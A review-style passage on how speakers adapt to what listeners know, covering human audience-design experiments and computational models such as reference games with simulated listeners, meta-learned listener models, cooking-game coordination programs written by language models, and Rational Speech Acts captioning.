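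A study of 20 people could miss a modest effect. The partners also gave little sign of needing help, since the non-native confederates were students at an English-speaking university and the participants never learned whether their partner had picked the right cartoon. *Efficient adaptation to listener proficiency* reports the opposite result with listeners who had a clearer need. People who described a picture book to children or adults still learning the language used more full noun phrases than those who described it to proficient speakers. In an earlier study by Bortfeld and Brennan, native speakers adopted their non-native partners' odd but understandable phrases, such as "you can shake your body" for a rocking chair. Priming could also explain part of that, since the phrases came from the partners.

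The clarity of speech provides stronger evidence against audience design. In *Controlling the Intelligibility of Referring Expressions in Dialogue*, Bard, Anderson and colleagues (2000) used recordings of the Map Task, in which one person describes a route so that a partner can draw it on another map. The two maps deliberately differ in some of their landmarks, and neither partner can see the other's map (*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, 2025). Bard and colleagues tested how well people who had not heard the conversations could understand landmark names taken from the recordings.

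Speakers usually pronounce a word less clearly the second time they use it, which does little harm if the listener heard it the first time. But speakers who described a map to one listener and then to another also pronounced the landmark names less clearly the second time, although the second listener had never heard them. They also became less clear after the listener told them that the landmark was missing from the other map. Names lost as much clarity when the speaker repeated a name the partner had introduced, whether or not the speaker could see the landmark. In all four experiments, clarity depended on what the speaker had already said or heard, not on what the listener needed.

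Choice of words seems to follow the listener more closely than pronunciation does. In a later study by Bard and Aylett, speakers moved from full phrases such as "the mountain" to "it" as they repeatedly mentioned a landmark to one partner, but stopped simplifying when they had a new one. People also go back to longer descriptions when a naive partner takes over, which *From partners to populations* (2021) treats as a signature of partner-specific knowledge. Bard and colleagues explained their own results by distinguishing a fast process that depends on the speaker's knowledge from a slow, optional one that infers what the listener knows. Speakers may not have time for the slow process when they pronounce words.

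### Planned from the start or corrected afterwards

The idea of a fast process and a slow one is central to a dispute that William Horton and Boaz Keysar put into testable form in 1996. On one view, which they called initial design, speakers use what they share with a partner from the moment they begin planning a sentence. On the other, monitoring and adjustment, the first plan rests on the speaker's own knowledge, and the speaker then checks it against what the partner knows and corrects it if necessary. The correction can happen before the speaker says anything, so a well-adapted sentence doesn't settle the matter. The Boston pedestrians are compatible with either view. The two differ in what they predict when correction is difficult:

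| | Initial design | Monitoring and adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker has to hurry | Still adapts to the partner | Falls back on own knowledge |
| Speaker is distracted or has a heavy memory load | Still adapts | Adapts less |
| Where help for the listener appears | Built into the sentence | Often added late, or after a failure |

Horton and Keysar had speakers describe a figure on a screen so that a listener could recognise it. A second figure appeared nearby, such as a larger circle next to the target circle. The word "small" makes sense to a listener who can see both circles, but helps much less if only the speaker can see the larger one. When speakers had plenty of time, they used such comparisons more often if the listener could see the second figure. When they had to start speaking quickly, this difference disappeared. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what to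 say from their own point of view, and that hurried speakers have no time to correct the plan.

The effects of time pressure show that taking a partner's knowledge into account requires effort, but not that speakers always do so in a separate, later step. A hurried speaker might instead drop a demanding part of a single plan.

Later experiments used invented names, which listeners can understand only if they have learned them. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reviews several of these. Wu and Keysar taught pairs of people overlapping sets of names and found that speakers who shared most of the names with their partner were also more likely to use names the partner had never learned. They took this as a sign that speakers roughly estimate how much knowledge they share instead of keeping track of each name. Heller and colleagues repeated the experiment and looked at whole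 sentences. When speakers used a name their partner didn't know, they almost always added a description. Counting names alone had missed these descriptions, which made speakers seem to ignore what their partner didn't know. Further studies suggested that speakers had planned the descriptions from the start.

Gorman and colleagues then asked why speakers mention names that the listener doesn't know. If they did so to teach the names, as the experts did with the postcards, they should stop when each item appears only once, but they did it more. Speakers were also much less likely to use an unfamiliar name on its own if they had learned the shared names together with their partner than if an experimenter had only told them which names the partner knew. Those who had only been told more often combined names with descriptions, apparently because they were less sure what their partner knew. Much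 of what looks like egocentric speech may therefore come from difficulty remembering who knows what.

People's estimates of what others know are good overall, but biased towards their own knowledge. Fussell and Krauss asked students at Columbia University to estimate how many others would recognise pictures of public figures, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the actual rates. But about half of the students could name General Alexander Haig, and they thought him much easier to recognise than the other students did. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus argue that this bias may be reasonable at the start of a conversation, because people mostly talk to others who resemble them. Their own knowledge is therefore a good first estimate, which they can revise as evidence comes in.

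More recent models give up the strict order of stages. Heller, Mozuraitis and their colleagues proposed that people consider their own view and their partner's at the same time, giving each a weight. Weighting the two about equally explained earlier results better than relying on either alone. Hawkins and colleagues propose that people choose the weight by comparing the expected gain in understanding with the mental effort of taking the partner's view. In their simulations, an intermediate weight is the best compromise. Under this account, a hurried speaker relies more on her own view because the effort counts for more when time is short, and a listener pays more attention to the speaker's view when the speaker proves unhelpful. For most of the older experiments, the model makes nearly the same predictions as the one it extends. The evidence specifically in its favour therefore comes mainly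 from two findings: speakers gave longer descriptions when part of the display was covered, and listeners made fewer errors as they got used to a scripted speaker.

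## Working out what a new listener knows from a few exchanges

The people in Srinivas and colleagues' study had to discover only one gap in one listener, and they adapted slowly and incompletely. A speaker that meets many listeners with different gaps needs a faster method. Researchers have tried to provide one by training speakers on a population of artificial listeners. The speaker can then learn which gaps tend to occur together and infer a new listener's gaps from a few successful and failed exchanges.

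### Two pictures and one attribute

*Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* uses a very small reference game. Both players see the same two pictures, such as photos of two birds. The speaker knows which picture is the target and sends one attribute, such as "brown back", and the listener chooses a picture. The listener always receives the attribute correctly, and all listeners follow the same rules, so the speaker only has to learn which attributes this listener understands.

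The listeners are simulations. A vision network rates how strongly each picture shows each attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener subtracts one rating from the other and compares the difference with its own threshold for that attribute. If the difference is below the threshold, it picks a picture at random. Otherwise it picks the picture with the higher rating with probability p, and picks at random the rest of the time. When the attribute is stronger in the target and the difference reaches the threshold, the listener's chance of success is

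success = p + (1 − p)/2

Suppose "brown back" has a strength of 0.70 in the target and 0.55 in the other picture. The difference of 0.15 is enough for a listener with a threshold of 0.10. If its p is 1, it always follows the clue and finds the target. If its p is 0.6, it follows the clue 60% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the remaining 40%, so it succeeds 80% of the time. A listener with a threshold of 0.30 has to guess, so it succeeds 50% of the time whatever its p. If the speaker names an attribute that is stronger in the wrong picture, a listener who understands it perfectly will choose the wrong picture.

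The researchers gave listeners only two levels of understanding. When a listener understands an attribute, the threshold is low and p is 1. When it doesn't, the threshold is high and p is below 1, but the listener can still notice a large difference. In the researchers' example, someone with a poor grasp of "red" may not be able to tell the red of a tomato from that of a cherry, but can tell a fire truck from water.

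The population had 25 groups of 100 listeners. Each group had its own likelihood of understanding each attribute, so its members had similar but not identical gaps. This similarity lets the speaker judge a new listener quickly. If listeners who miss "brown back" usually miss "orange legs" as well, the speaker can learn something about both from one failure.

### Practice games and evaluation games

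The speaker plays several practice games with each new listener, then evaluation games that measure what the speaker has learned. The speaker has two main parts, a memory and a value estimate.

The memory is a recurrent neural network that carries a summary from one game to the next. After each game it receives the attribute the speaker sent and the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It resets for each new listener, so everything it stores about that listener comes from these games.

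The value estimate comes from a second network, which uses the memory's summary and the differences between the two pictures to predict the average result of sending each attribute. The researchers trained it to minimise the squared error between its predictions and the actual results. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an estimate of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of success (0.8 − 0.2).

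In the evaluation games, the speaker always sends the attribute with the highest estimate. For example, "brown back" might start at 0.9 for a pair of birds and "spotted belly" at 0.6. After two losses with colour words, the estimate for "brown back" might fall to 0.1. The speaker would then send "spotted belly", although the backs of the two birds differ as much as before.

A speaker that always sends its best guess in practice games learns little about the other attributes, so the researchers compared several ways of exploring. The "epsilon-greedy" speaker usually sends the attribute with the highest estimated value but sometimes sends a random one. The "active" speaker chooses its practice attributes with a separate network, which is rewarded according to how accurate the value estimates are in the evaluation games. Losing a practice game can therefore increase this network's reward if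 the loss is informative. A third speaker sends random attributes in practice and uses its value estimates only in the evaluation games.

The researchers ran the game on three collections of pictures, showing animals, scenes and birds. Within about 20 games, the epsilon-greedy and active speakers identified the attributes that a listener misunderstood, at least five times faster than the speaker that practised at random. They also beat a "reactive" speaker with no trained memory, which kept sending one attribute until it lost and then switched to another. This is a weak baseline because it ignores the pictures, and will send "brown back" even when the wrong bird has the browner back. For a fairer comparison, the researchers tested an otherwise identical speaker with its memory's summary replaced by zeros. The speaker with a working memory did better on all three collections, and its results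 improved as it played more games with the same listener.

The elaborate reward used to train the active speaker brought no clear benefit, since this speaker's results were nearly identical to those of the epsilon-greedy speaker. Two NeurIPS reviewers of *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* asked for a comparison with a simpler reward for winning the practice games. They accepted the paper's main findings but thought the researchers had not addressed this request.

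### What the memory records

A rising score doesn't show whether the memory sorts listeners by what they understand. To test this, the researchers played about 50,000 sequences of games, collected the memory's summary from each, and had a standard algorithm sort the summaries into 25 clusters. They then compared these clusters with the 25 groups from which they had drawn the listeners, using a measure called the variation of information:

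VI = H(C) + H(C′) − 2 I(C, C′)

Here C is the true grouping and C′ the recovered one. H measures how much information it takes to say which group a listener belongs to, and I measures how much information the two groupings share. The result is 0 when the groupings match exactly and rises as they diverge. Every trained speaker's clusters were closer to the true groups than random clusters were, but the randomly practising speaker's clusters improved much more slowly. The speaker never received the group labels, so it had learned the groups from wins and losses.

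The researchers created new listeners for the test but drew them from the same 25 groups as the training listeners, so the speaker could recognise a new listener's type from training. Listeners with a new combination of gaps would be a harder test.

The researchers also tracked what the speaker said to colour-blind listeners, one of five groups in a smaller demonstration with the bird pictures. The speaker began with the attributes that best separated the birds, such as "brown back" and "rufous belly", and lost. By the tenth game it sometimes chose a pattern, such as a spotted belly, over orange legs. By the hundredth it almost always used attributes other than colour, such as a duck-like shape or the presence of an eyebrow. This change fits the listeners' colour blindness, as it should if the speaker was adapting to them, but the researchers illustrated it with a handful of bird pairs and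 did not count words.

In all these experiments, the speaker and the listeners used the same vision network. When the researchers gave the speaker one network and the listeners another, performance fell sharply. The speaker still beat one that chose attributes at random, and on the animal pictures it still improved with more games. But the memory could no longer compensate fully, because the speaker's ratings had become a poor guide to what the listener saw. If the speaker chooses "spotted belly" because it sees a large difference, but the listener's network rates both bellies as equally spotted, the listener will guess and they will win only half the time. This result matters most for any use with people, who also see differently from the speaker, but the study had no human listeners.

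### Listeners who know different languages

The speaker in the bird game learns which attributes to avoid. In *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021) asked whether a speaker could learn to predict how a new listener would react to whole sentences. Their listeners knew different languages and chose among ten similar photographs.

Zhu and colleagues used Google Translate to turn English captions into nine other languages, including German, Japanese and Greek. Each listener had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, divided at random among the ten languages, so one might know mostly Italian and a little Chinese. Within each language, it knew the most frequent words. The researchers trained each listener only on captions with at most one word outside its vocabulary. They made 120 listeners and used 80 to train the speaker's model of listeners, 20 for tuning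 and 20 for the final test.

For each target, the speaker produced five captions in each of the ten languages. A listener model with the same network design as the listeners estimated how likely each of the 50 captions was to lead this listener to the target, and the speaker sent the one with the highest estimate. After every game, the model received the pictures, the caption and the listener's choice.

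A network normally needs far more than a few games to learn a new task. Zhu and colleagues therefore used meta-learning, which trains a network to be easy to retrain. They took a few games from one training listener and fitted a copy of the model to them in five small steps. They then tested the copy on another game with the same listener and changed the original model's starting weights so that the next copy would predict better. After many repetitions across 80 listeners, a few small adjustments were enough to fit the model to a new listener. During this training, the model chose half of the captions and the rest were picked at random, so that the data included listeners' reactions to captions the model would have rejected.

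Each test session lasted 20 games with one new listener. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Speaker | Average success |
|---|---|
| No listener model | 37.4% |
| Model of a generic listener (Rational Speech Acts) | 42.8% |
| Model adjusted to this listener | 58.2% |
| The actual listener in place of the model | 91.2% |

The last row shows how well the speaker would do with the same 50 captions if it predicted every reaction perfectly. The adjusted model gained 20.8 of the 53.8 points between no model and perfect prediction, or 39%, which left it 33 points short. The generic model gained only 10%, so most of the improvement came from training on varied listeners and adjusting to the one at hand. The adjusted model's predictions also became more accurate during the sessions, direct evidence that it was learning about the individual listener.

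The listeners' gaps were mainly in words, and the remedy was usually to find the right language. This is simpler than describing broccoli to a listener who has never seen it, because the model only had to choose from 50 finished captions, which nearly always included one the listener could use.

In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues made detailed messages costly. A listener carried out household tasks in a simulated home, following instructions at four levels of detail. "Cool the wine bottle" covers a whole series of actions, while "walk to the fridge" covers one. Listeners had trained on different mixtures of the four levels. In the researchers' example, a listener told to cool the bottle goes to the microwave, and the speaker switches to step-by-step instructions. The speaker chose the message with the highest value of

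P(right action | message, past games) × e^(−κ × cost)

where the cost doubled with each step towards more detail, from 2 for a whole task to 16 for a single action. The constant κ sets how much the speaker economises. With κ at 0, the speaker gave mostly single actions. With κ at 1 or 2, it still achieved more at lower cost than a speaker that chose levels at random. With κ at 10, it gave mostly whole-task instructions and did no better than the random speaker. If the price of detail is too high, a good model of the listener is useless, because the speaker won't send the messages that the model recommends.

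### Programs that learn a stranger's code

The listeners in both studies were frozen, so only the speaker could adapt. Recent work lets both players learn during the game. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated kitchens in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together. In two of the kitchens, called "test-time protocol formation", only one cook can see which dish to make. That cook can signal by placing items on a counter or moving about, but the signals have no fixed meaning. The cooks' only reliable feedback is a sign that a delivery was correct. Correct deliveries earn 20 points and wrong ones lose 20.

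This is a reference game in which the dishes are the candidates and the signals are the messages. Cooks that train together settle on a code, but a cook from another training run doesn't know it. To see how cooks do with strangers, Gessler and colleagues paired cooks from separate training runs, a test known as cross-play. All four training methods they tried scored between −81 and 23 in cross-play in these two kitchens. A strongly negative score means the cooks kept confidently delivering the wrong dish. The researchers concluded that progress would need fundamentally new methods.

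Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that frontier language models could already coordinate with unfamiliar partners by writing programs. Each model had two hours to write and revise a program for both cooks. It could run the program against itself but not against the programs it would later be paired with. It had no access to the simulator's source code or the internet. The instructions asked for a program that would work with independently written partners and left the strategy to the model. Once finished, the program ran without further help from the model. Each model wrote six programs in separate sessions, and the researchers ran 1,024 games for every pairing.

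The table gives average scores in the two kitchens. "Own partner" means both cooks come from the same run, and "stranger" means they come from separate runs of the same method or model.

| Method or model | Simple kitchen, own partner | Simple kitchen, stranger | Wide kitchen, own partner | Wide kitchen, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training together (self-play) | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Training with a varied population | 35 | 6 | 95 | 23 |
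| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54 | 8 | 67 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

In the simple kitchen, programs written by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 lost almost no performance when paired with unfamiliar partners, and those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came close. Programs from the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did about as badly as the older training methods, so the result depends on using a capable model. Programs written by different models also worked together.

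The programs make explicit what the earlier speakers learned implicitly. One of Astra's programs for the simple kitchen lists the ways the partner might read each arrangement of markers and gives each reading a probability. When the partner starts cooking, the program multiplies each reading's probability by 0.98 if the reading predicted the ingredient being cooked, by 0.02 if it predicted a different one, and by 0.35 if the partner would not have recognised the message under that reading. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

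Suppose there are two soups, onion and tomato, and three equally likely readings of a marker: "onion", "tomato" and "unrecognised". After the partner sees the marker and starts an onion soup, the probabilities become 73%, 1% and 26%. The program then scores each possible message by taking the probability that the partner will make the requested soup and subtracting both the probability that it will make the wrong one and a quarter of the probability that it won't recognise the message. This marker now scores about 0.65 as a request for onion soup and −0.78 as a request for tomato.

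If the partner responds to the same marker with tomato soup the next time, the probabilities become 8%, 36% and 56%. It is now most likely that the partner doesn't recognise the marker, so it becomes worth trying another. Before each update, the program moves the probabilities 15% of the way back to their starting values to allow for a partner that changes its code. If the pot stays empty for long enough while the message is in place, the program treats this as strong evidence that the partner didn't recognise the message.

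A high score with strangers doesn't show that the *speaker* adapted. In one of Fable 5.1's programs for the wide kitchen, the informed cook always signals by standing on the left or the right, and the other cook does all the learning by weighing 17 possible explanations of the signal. In other programs, both cooks adapt, and the cook may treat a changed signal during cooking as a correction. Chirra and colleagues report one score for the pair, which doesn't distinguish between these strategies.

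Some of the success may also come from training on similar text, which might lead models to similar codes or let them remember the benchmark. The Claude models could name all six kitchens in the original benchmark, but Astra could name none and still beat every earlier method with strangers. The researchers also built two new kitchens, where programs from separate runs still worked well together. They caution that none of this shows safe or effective coordination with people.

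### When a wrong choice means something else

All these speakers learn from failures, but a failure is useful only if the speaker is right about its cause. *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* lists three possible causes of a wrong guess: the listener misunderstands the game, the language or the concept. The researchers removed the first two by design. In their simulation, a listener who understands an attribute never errs when the pictures clearly differ in it, so one such error proves that the listener doesn't understand the attribute. A right choice proves much less, because a listener who guesses will be right half the time.

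A loss can still be ambiguous. If two birds have almost equally brown backs, the difference falls below the listener's threshold, so even a listener who understands "brown" perfectly will guess and may be wrong. The memory receives only the attribute and the result, not the pictures, so it records that loss in the same way as a loss with a colour-blind listener. The value network takes the pictures as input and can learn to avoid attributes that barely differ, which makes such losses rarer.

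People also make careless mistakes. Suppose that listeners who understand an attribute still choose wrongly 10% of the time, and that those who don't understand it guess between two pictures. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a listener understands the attribute after a wrong choice:

| Assumption | After one wrong choice | After two wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Half of listeners understand; they never slip | 0% | 0% |
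| Half of listeners understand; they slip 10% of the time | 17% | 4% |
| 90% of listeners understand; they slip 10% of the time | 64% | 26% |

If most people know a word, a listener who gets it wrong once has more likely slipped than not known it. A speaker that stopped using the word after one mistake would usually be wrong about the listener and might never find out. In the middle row, the listener would have to make three right choices after the mistake to bring the chance that they know the word back above 50%, and a speaker that avoids the word never sees any. Exploration therefore matters after a failure as well as before it.

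How much a speaker can learn from a success or a failure depends on the number of pictures. The listeners that Zhu and colleagues trained succeeded 81.6% of the time on captions within their own vocabulary, so they failed nearly a fifth of the time even when they knew the words. If a listener who lacks the words picks at random among ten pictures, a right choice is about eight times as likely from a listener who knows them, and a wrong choice is about five times as likely from one who doesn't. With ten pictures, the speaker therefore learns more from a success than from a failure, the reverse of the bird game. The listener model can learn these odds from its training listeners, so it doesn't have to assume that every error reflects a gap in vocabulary. However, those listeners were fixed networks, which don't get tired or distracted as people do.

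A listener who hasn't met certain signals before can also look like one who doesn't know the code. Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a game where one player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button lights a bulb whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so the second player can always work out the answer. Pairs that trained together still failed with new partners, because the second player had seen only the bulbs its own partner used. A second player that trained with a partner pressing buttons at random got perfect scores with everyone. The failing players therefore needed more varied training rather than a partner who signalled differently.

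Speakers can separate these causes by looking at the pattern of errors. Carelessness should affect all words about equally, while a gap in knowledge affects only some. An ambiguous message should also mislead an informed listener, so playing the same message to one would reveal the ambiguity. Speakers can then look at which picture the listener chose by mistake, not just whether the choice was right.

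Slowness needs a different check, because a slow partner and a confused one both leave the pot empty. In a session log that Chirra and colleagues reproduce, Fable 5.1 had written a program that changed its signaling code when the partner seemed not to understand. It then tested the program with partners that worked at half speed. The program scored about 102 to 104, compared with 180 when paired with itself, but it made no harmful changes of code. According to the same log, Fable 5.1 did not fix the program's incompatibility with a partner that signaled by the number of markers rather than their positions.

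## An expert speaker that learns from a layman's mistakes

The speakers in the previous section practised on many listeners before they met a new one, but the expert speaker in the broccoli game has no such practice. It sends forty messages about the same four pictures to a single layman, a network that never saw broccoli in training. Greco and colleagues used Rational Speech Acts (RSA), the theory behind the earlier model of speakers who face covered cells, to let the speaker learn from the layman's wrong choices.

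### How a rational speaker chooses a message

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, set out the theory in a single page. It starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows what each word means but does not ask why the speaker chose it. This listener rules out the images that a message does not fit and guesses among the rest, so a word that fits two images leads to the target half of the time. The speaker imagines this listener's reaction to every possible message and chooses accordingly:

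P(message | target) ∝ exp(α × [log L(target | message) − cost(message)])

L(target | message) is the literal listener's chance of picking the target, and ∝ means that the speaker rescales the scores to add up to 1. The number α is the speaker's rationality. At 0, the speaker picks a message at random. At 1, if messages have no cost, it sends each one with probability proportional to its chance of success, and at high values it almost always sends the best one. Whenever α is above 0, it never sends a false message, because L is then zero.

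*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) shows that this formula quantifies three of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation: be truthful, give enough information and be economical. The cost term represents economy, and researchers define it to suit the task. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024), it is the logarithm of the message's length, so a two-word message must double the listener's chance of success to score as high as a one-word message. In *Communicate to Play* (2024), which applies the theory to Codenames, a game in which players give each other clues to words, the cost is the risk that the partner guesses a word that ends the turn or loses the game.

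A listener can reason about the speaker in the same way. Suppose there is a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use only one word. A speaker who means the blue circle will say "circle" two times out of three, because "blue" also fits the blue square. No word fits only the blue square, so a speaker who means it will say "blue" half of the time. A listener who hears "blue" should therefore infer the blue square with a probability of 60%. Frank and Goodman tested the theory on 745 people recruited online, and listeners who heard "blue" did choose the blue square most often.

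Speakers are less economical than the theory suggests. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, cite two studies in which 30% and 50% of speakers used adjectives the listener did not need. They argue that this can still be rational, because a speaker is often unsure what the listener knows or will catch. RSA remains a dominant approach in computational work on how people use language in context, according to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026).

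### Whose reaction the speaker imagines

Frank and Goodman's speakers are as informative as they need to be, given what both partners know in *common*. When the partners know different things, how informative the speaker is depends on whose understanding the speaker uses for L.

Suppose there are four images and, unlike in the broccoli game, only the target shows broccoli. The target and one other image show something green. The speaker can say "broccoli" or "green", α is 1, and both words have an utterance cost of 0. An informed listener who hears "broccoli" always finds the target, and one who hears "green" finds it half the time. The scores are 1 and 1/2, so a speaker that plans for this listener says "broccoli" with probability 2/3.

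The word "broccoli" rules out nothing for a novice who doesn't know it, so the novice has a one in four chance of finding the target. "Green" still gives the novice a one in two chance. A speaker that plans for the novice therefore scores the words 1/4 and 1/2, and says "green" with probability 2/3. The table shows how often each listener finds the target.

| Speaker | Informed listener | Novice |
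|---|---|---|
| Egocentric (says "broccoli" 2/3 of the time) | 83% | 33% |
| Plans for the novice (says "green" 2/3 of the time) | 67% | 42% |

The novice gains 8 points and the informed listener loses 17, so the two-by-two test gives a difference of 25 points. The novice's gain is small because a speaker with α at 1 still sends the worse word a third of the time. If each speaker always sent the word it rated best, the novice's accuracy would rise from 25% to 50%, and the informed listener's would fall from 100% to 50%. A speaker that mistakes an expert for a novice therefore greatly reduces the expert's accuracy.

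Having more messages to choose from also helps. If the speaker can also say "green clumps", which fits only the target and which both listeners understand, the novice succeeds 60% of the time with the egocentric speaker and 75% with the one that plans for the novice. If the speakers also penalize longer messages, these figures fall to 50% and 65%, because "green clumps" is twice as long as the alternatives.

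### From single words to captions

A network that writes whole sentences cannot score every sentence it might write. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, solved this by applying the formula to each character as the network writes, so that each step involves about 30 possible characters rather than some 20,000 possible words. After each character, an internal listener updates its estimate of which picture the unfinished caption describes, and the speaker takes that estimate into account when choosing the next character.

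This internal listener is the speaker's own captioning network run in reverse. It calculates how likely the network would be to write the same text for each picture. Suppose the network would describe a red bus as "bus" or "red bus" equally often, and a bus of another colour always as "bus". The listener then assigns the red bus a probability of only 1/3 when the text is "bus", compared with 1 when it is "red bus". With α at 1, the speaker writes "red bus" three times out of four.

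Cohn-Gordon and colleagues tested their speaker on 1,000 targets, each among ten similar pictures. The listener picked the target 48.9% of the time with captions from the plain captioning network and 68.0% of the time with captions from the RSA version. They trained the listener on a separate half of the data so that the speaker and listener would not be the same model, but both halves covered the same kinds of pictures. The listener therefore had no systematic gap in its knowledge, and the 19-point gain came entirely from captions that better distinguished similar pictures.

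The theory's idealised speaker never says anything false. That guarantee no longer holds when a trained captioning network replaces word meanings, because the network gives some probability to untrue captions and RSA can then favour one of them.

### Five speakers and one layman

Greco and colleagues took their photographs from MS-COCO, a large captioned collection. In each of eleven subject areas, they left one category out of the layman's training. The missing categories included broccoli, cows, umbrellas and stop signs. Each area had six sets of four similar pictures, two of the missing category and two of familiar things from the same area. This made 66 sets and 264 targets in each turn.

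Both players are small recurrent networks. The layman's weights never change during the game, so any improvement must come from the speaker's captions. Recent work starts from much larger vision-language models. For example, *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) trains one on estimates of where a listener looks while reading.

The speaker has two ways to learn. When the layman picks a wrong picture, the speaker stores it in a memory that belongs to that target. The next time the same target comes up, the speaker uses RSA to write a caption that separates the target from the stored pictures. When the layman picks the right picture, the speaker adjusts its weights so that the caption it has just written becomes more likely for that picture. This adjustment is the likelihood update. Greco and colleagues compared five speakers:

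| Speaker | Memory of wrong choices | Likelihood update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | No |
| Likelihood only | None | Yes |
| RSA | Kept for the whole game | No |
| RSA with likelihood | Kept for the whole game | Yes |
| RSA with likelihood and reset | Emptied when the layman finds that target | Yes |

The reset tests whether the speaker retains what it has learned. A speaker with a full memory can work out a suitable caption anew each time, but once the memory is empty, it has to rely on what the likelihood update stored in its weights.

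### Accuracy over ten turns

The RSA speaker was the most successful, both for objects the layman knew and for those it did not, followed by RSA with likelihood. The reset speaker struggled for the first five turns and improved steadily from the sixth. In a sample game, the layman failed to find one of the broccoli pictures in the first two turns. The speaker then used its memory to write a caption that worked, and by the eighth turn the layman could find the picture without help from the memory.

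The likelihood-only speaker did worse than the fixed speaker on familiar objects. A layman who guesses among four pictures is right a quarter of the time, so this speaker sometimes strengthens a caption that succeeded by luck. It also has no way to find a better caption after a failure.

Greco and colleagues repeated the games with an expert listener that had trained on the whole collection. With the fixed speaker, the expert listener found about 62% of the targets and the layman about 57%. With the RSA speaker, the expert listener found about 84% of them.

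RSA thus raised the accuracy of a listener with no missing categories by about 22 points, more than four times the 5-point gap between expert and layman. The fixed speaker's main problem was therefore that its captions were too vague to separate similar pictures, even for a listener that knew everything in them, more than a failure to allow for missing knowledge. The 5-point gap is uncertain, because each of the two accuracies rests on 264 targets and has a standard error of about 3 points. Running ten turns does not reduce this error, since the fixed speaker repeats the same captions every turn. However, the gap is an average over all targets, and half of them showed objects that the layman knew. If both listeners did equally well on those, the gap on the unfamiliar ones would be about 10 points.

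The way the memory works also suggests that the speaker mainly learned to discriminate between pictures. Its internal listener is built from its own captioning network, which can recognize broccoli. Suppose the layman confuses the two broccoli pictures, and only the target has a fork. "Broccoli" fits both pictures, so the internal listener gives it a 50% chance of success and gives "fork" 100%. The speaker switches from "broccoli" to "fork", which is what the layman needs, but it does so because "broccoli" fits both pictures. An expert listener who made the same mistake would get the same caption.

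If the layman had picked a carrot picture instead, the same reasoning would have favoured "broccoli", the one word the layman could not use. This rarely happened, because the layman seldom confused familiar objects with unfamiliar ones. The method worked partly because it could correct the layman's typical mistake.

The memory also gives the speaker information unrelated to the layman's knowledge, because each wrong choice shows it one of the distractors. After three different mistakes with one target, it has seen all four pictures. None of the five speakers saw all four from the start. Testing one that did would have shown how much of the gain came simply from seeing the distractors.

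The memory still holds some information about the particular listener, because it stores the pictures that this listener confuses with the target. Greco and colleagues consider a permanent memory resource-intensive and psychologically implausible, since it keeps growing. Within one set of four pictures, the memory soon fills up, but a speaker that discussed thousands of pictures would need a separate list of mistakes for each.

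### What changed in the captions

Greco and colleagues expected that a speaker adapting to the layman would write longer captions for unfamiliar objects, with more adjectives and fewer names. The table shows the percentage of words that were adjectives and the percentage that named the object's category, in the first and last turns.

| Speaker | Adjectives, unfamiliar objects | Adjectives, familiar objects | Category named, unfamiliar objects | Category named, familiar objects |
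|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.5 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Likelihood only | 6.0 → 5.3 | 4.4 → 5.4 | 10.8 → 10.3 | 10.0 → 10.4 |
| RSA | 4.5 → 5.1 | 4.7 → 5.4 | 9.7 → 10.2 | 9.7 → 10.2 |
| RSA with likelihood | 6.0 → 6.1 | 4.4 → 4.4 | 10.8 → 10.7 | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| RSA with likelihood and reset | 6.0 → 6.6 | 4.4 → 5.0 | 10.8 → 10.1 | 10.0 → 10.3 |

The reset speaker came closest to the prediction. As the game went on, it named unfamiliar categories less and familiar ones slightly more. It also ended with the largest share of adjectives for unfamiliar objects, but its adjective share rose by 0.6 points for both familiar and unfamiliar objects, so the increase doesn't show that it adapted to the layman's gaps in knowledge.

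The RSA speaker, which had the highest accuracy, does not fit the prediction. The share of its words that named unfamiliar categories rose from 9.7% to 10.2%, although the paper's text says this share fell for all the models. Part of the rise comes from shorter captions. The speaker used 1,086 words for unfamiliar objects in the first turn and 806 in the last, so mentions of unfamiliar categories fell from about 105 to about 82. All four adaptive speakers still ended with a higher share than the fixed speaker.

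Most of these changes are too small to interpret. Each percentage is based on roughly 700 to 1,900 words, and a 10% share of 900 words has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Only the difference in adjectives between the reset speaker and the fixed one (6.6% versus 4.5%) is about twice its standard error.

All four adaptive speakers also ended with shorter captions for unfamiliar objects than the fixed speaker's. People shorten descriptions that they repeat too, so shorter captions are not a failure in themselves. The reset speaker shortened its captions much less for unfamiliar objects (8%) than for familiar ones (23%), while the RSA speaker cut more for unfamiliar objects (26%) than for familiar ones (15%). Greco and colleagues counted words only in the games with the layman, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the speaker would have written the same captions for an expert.

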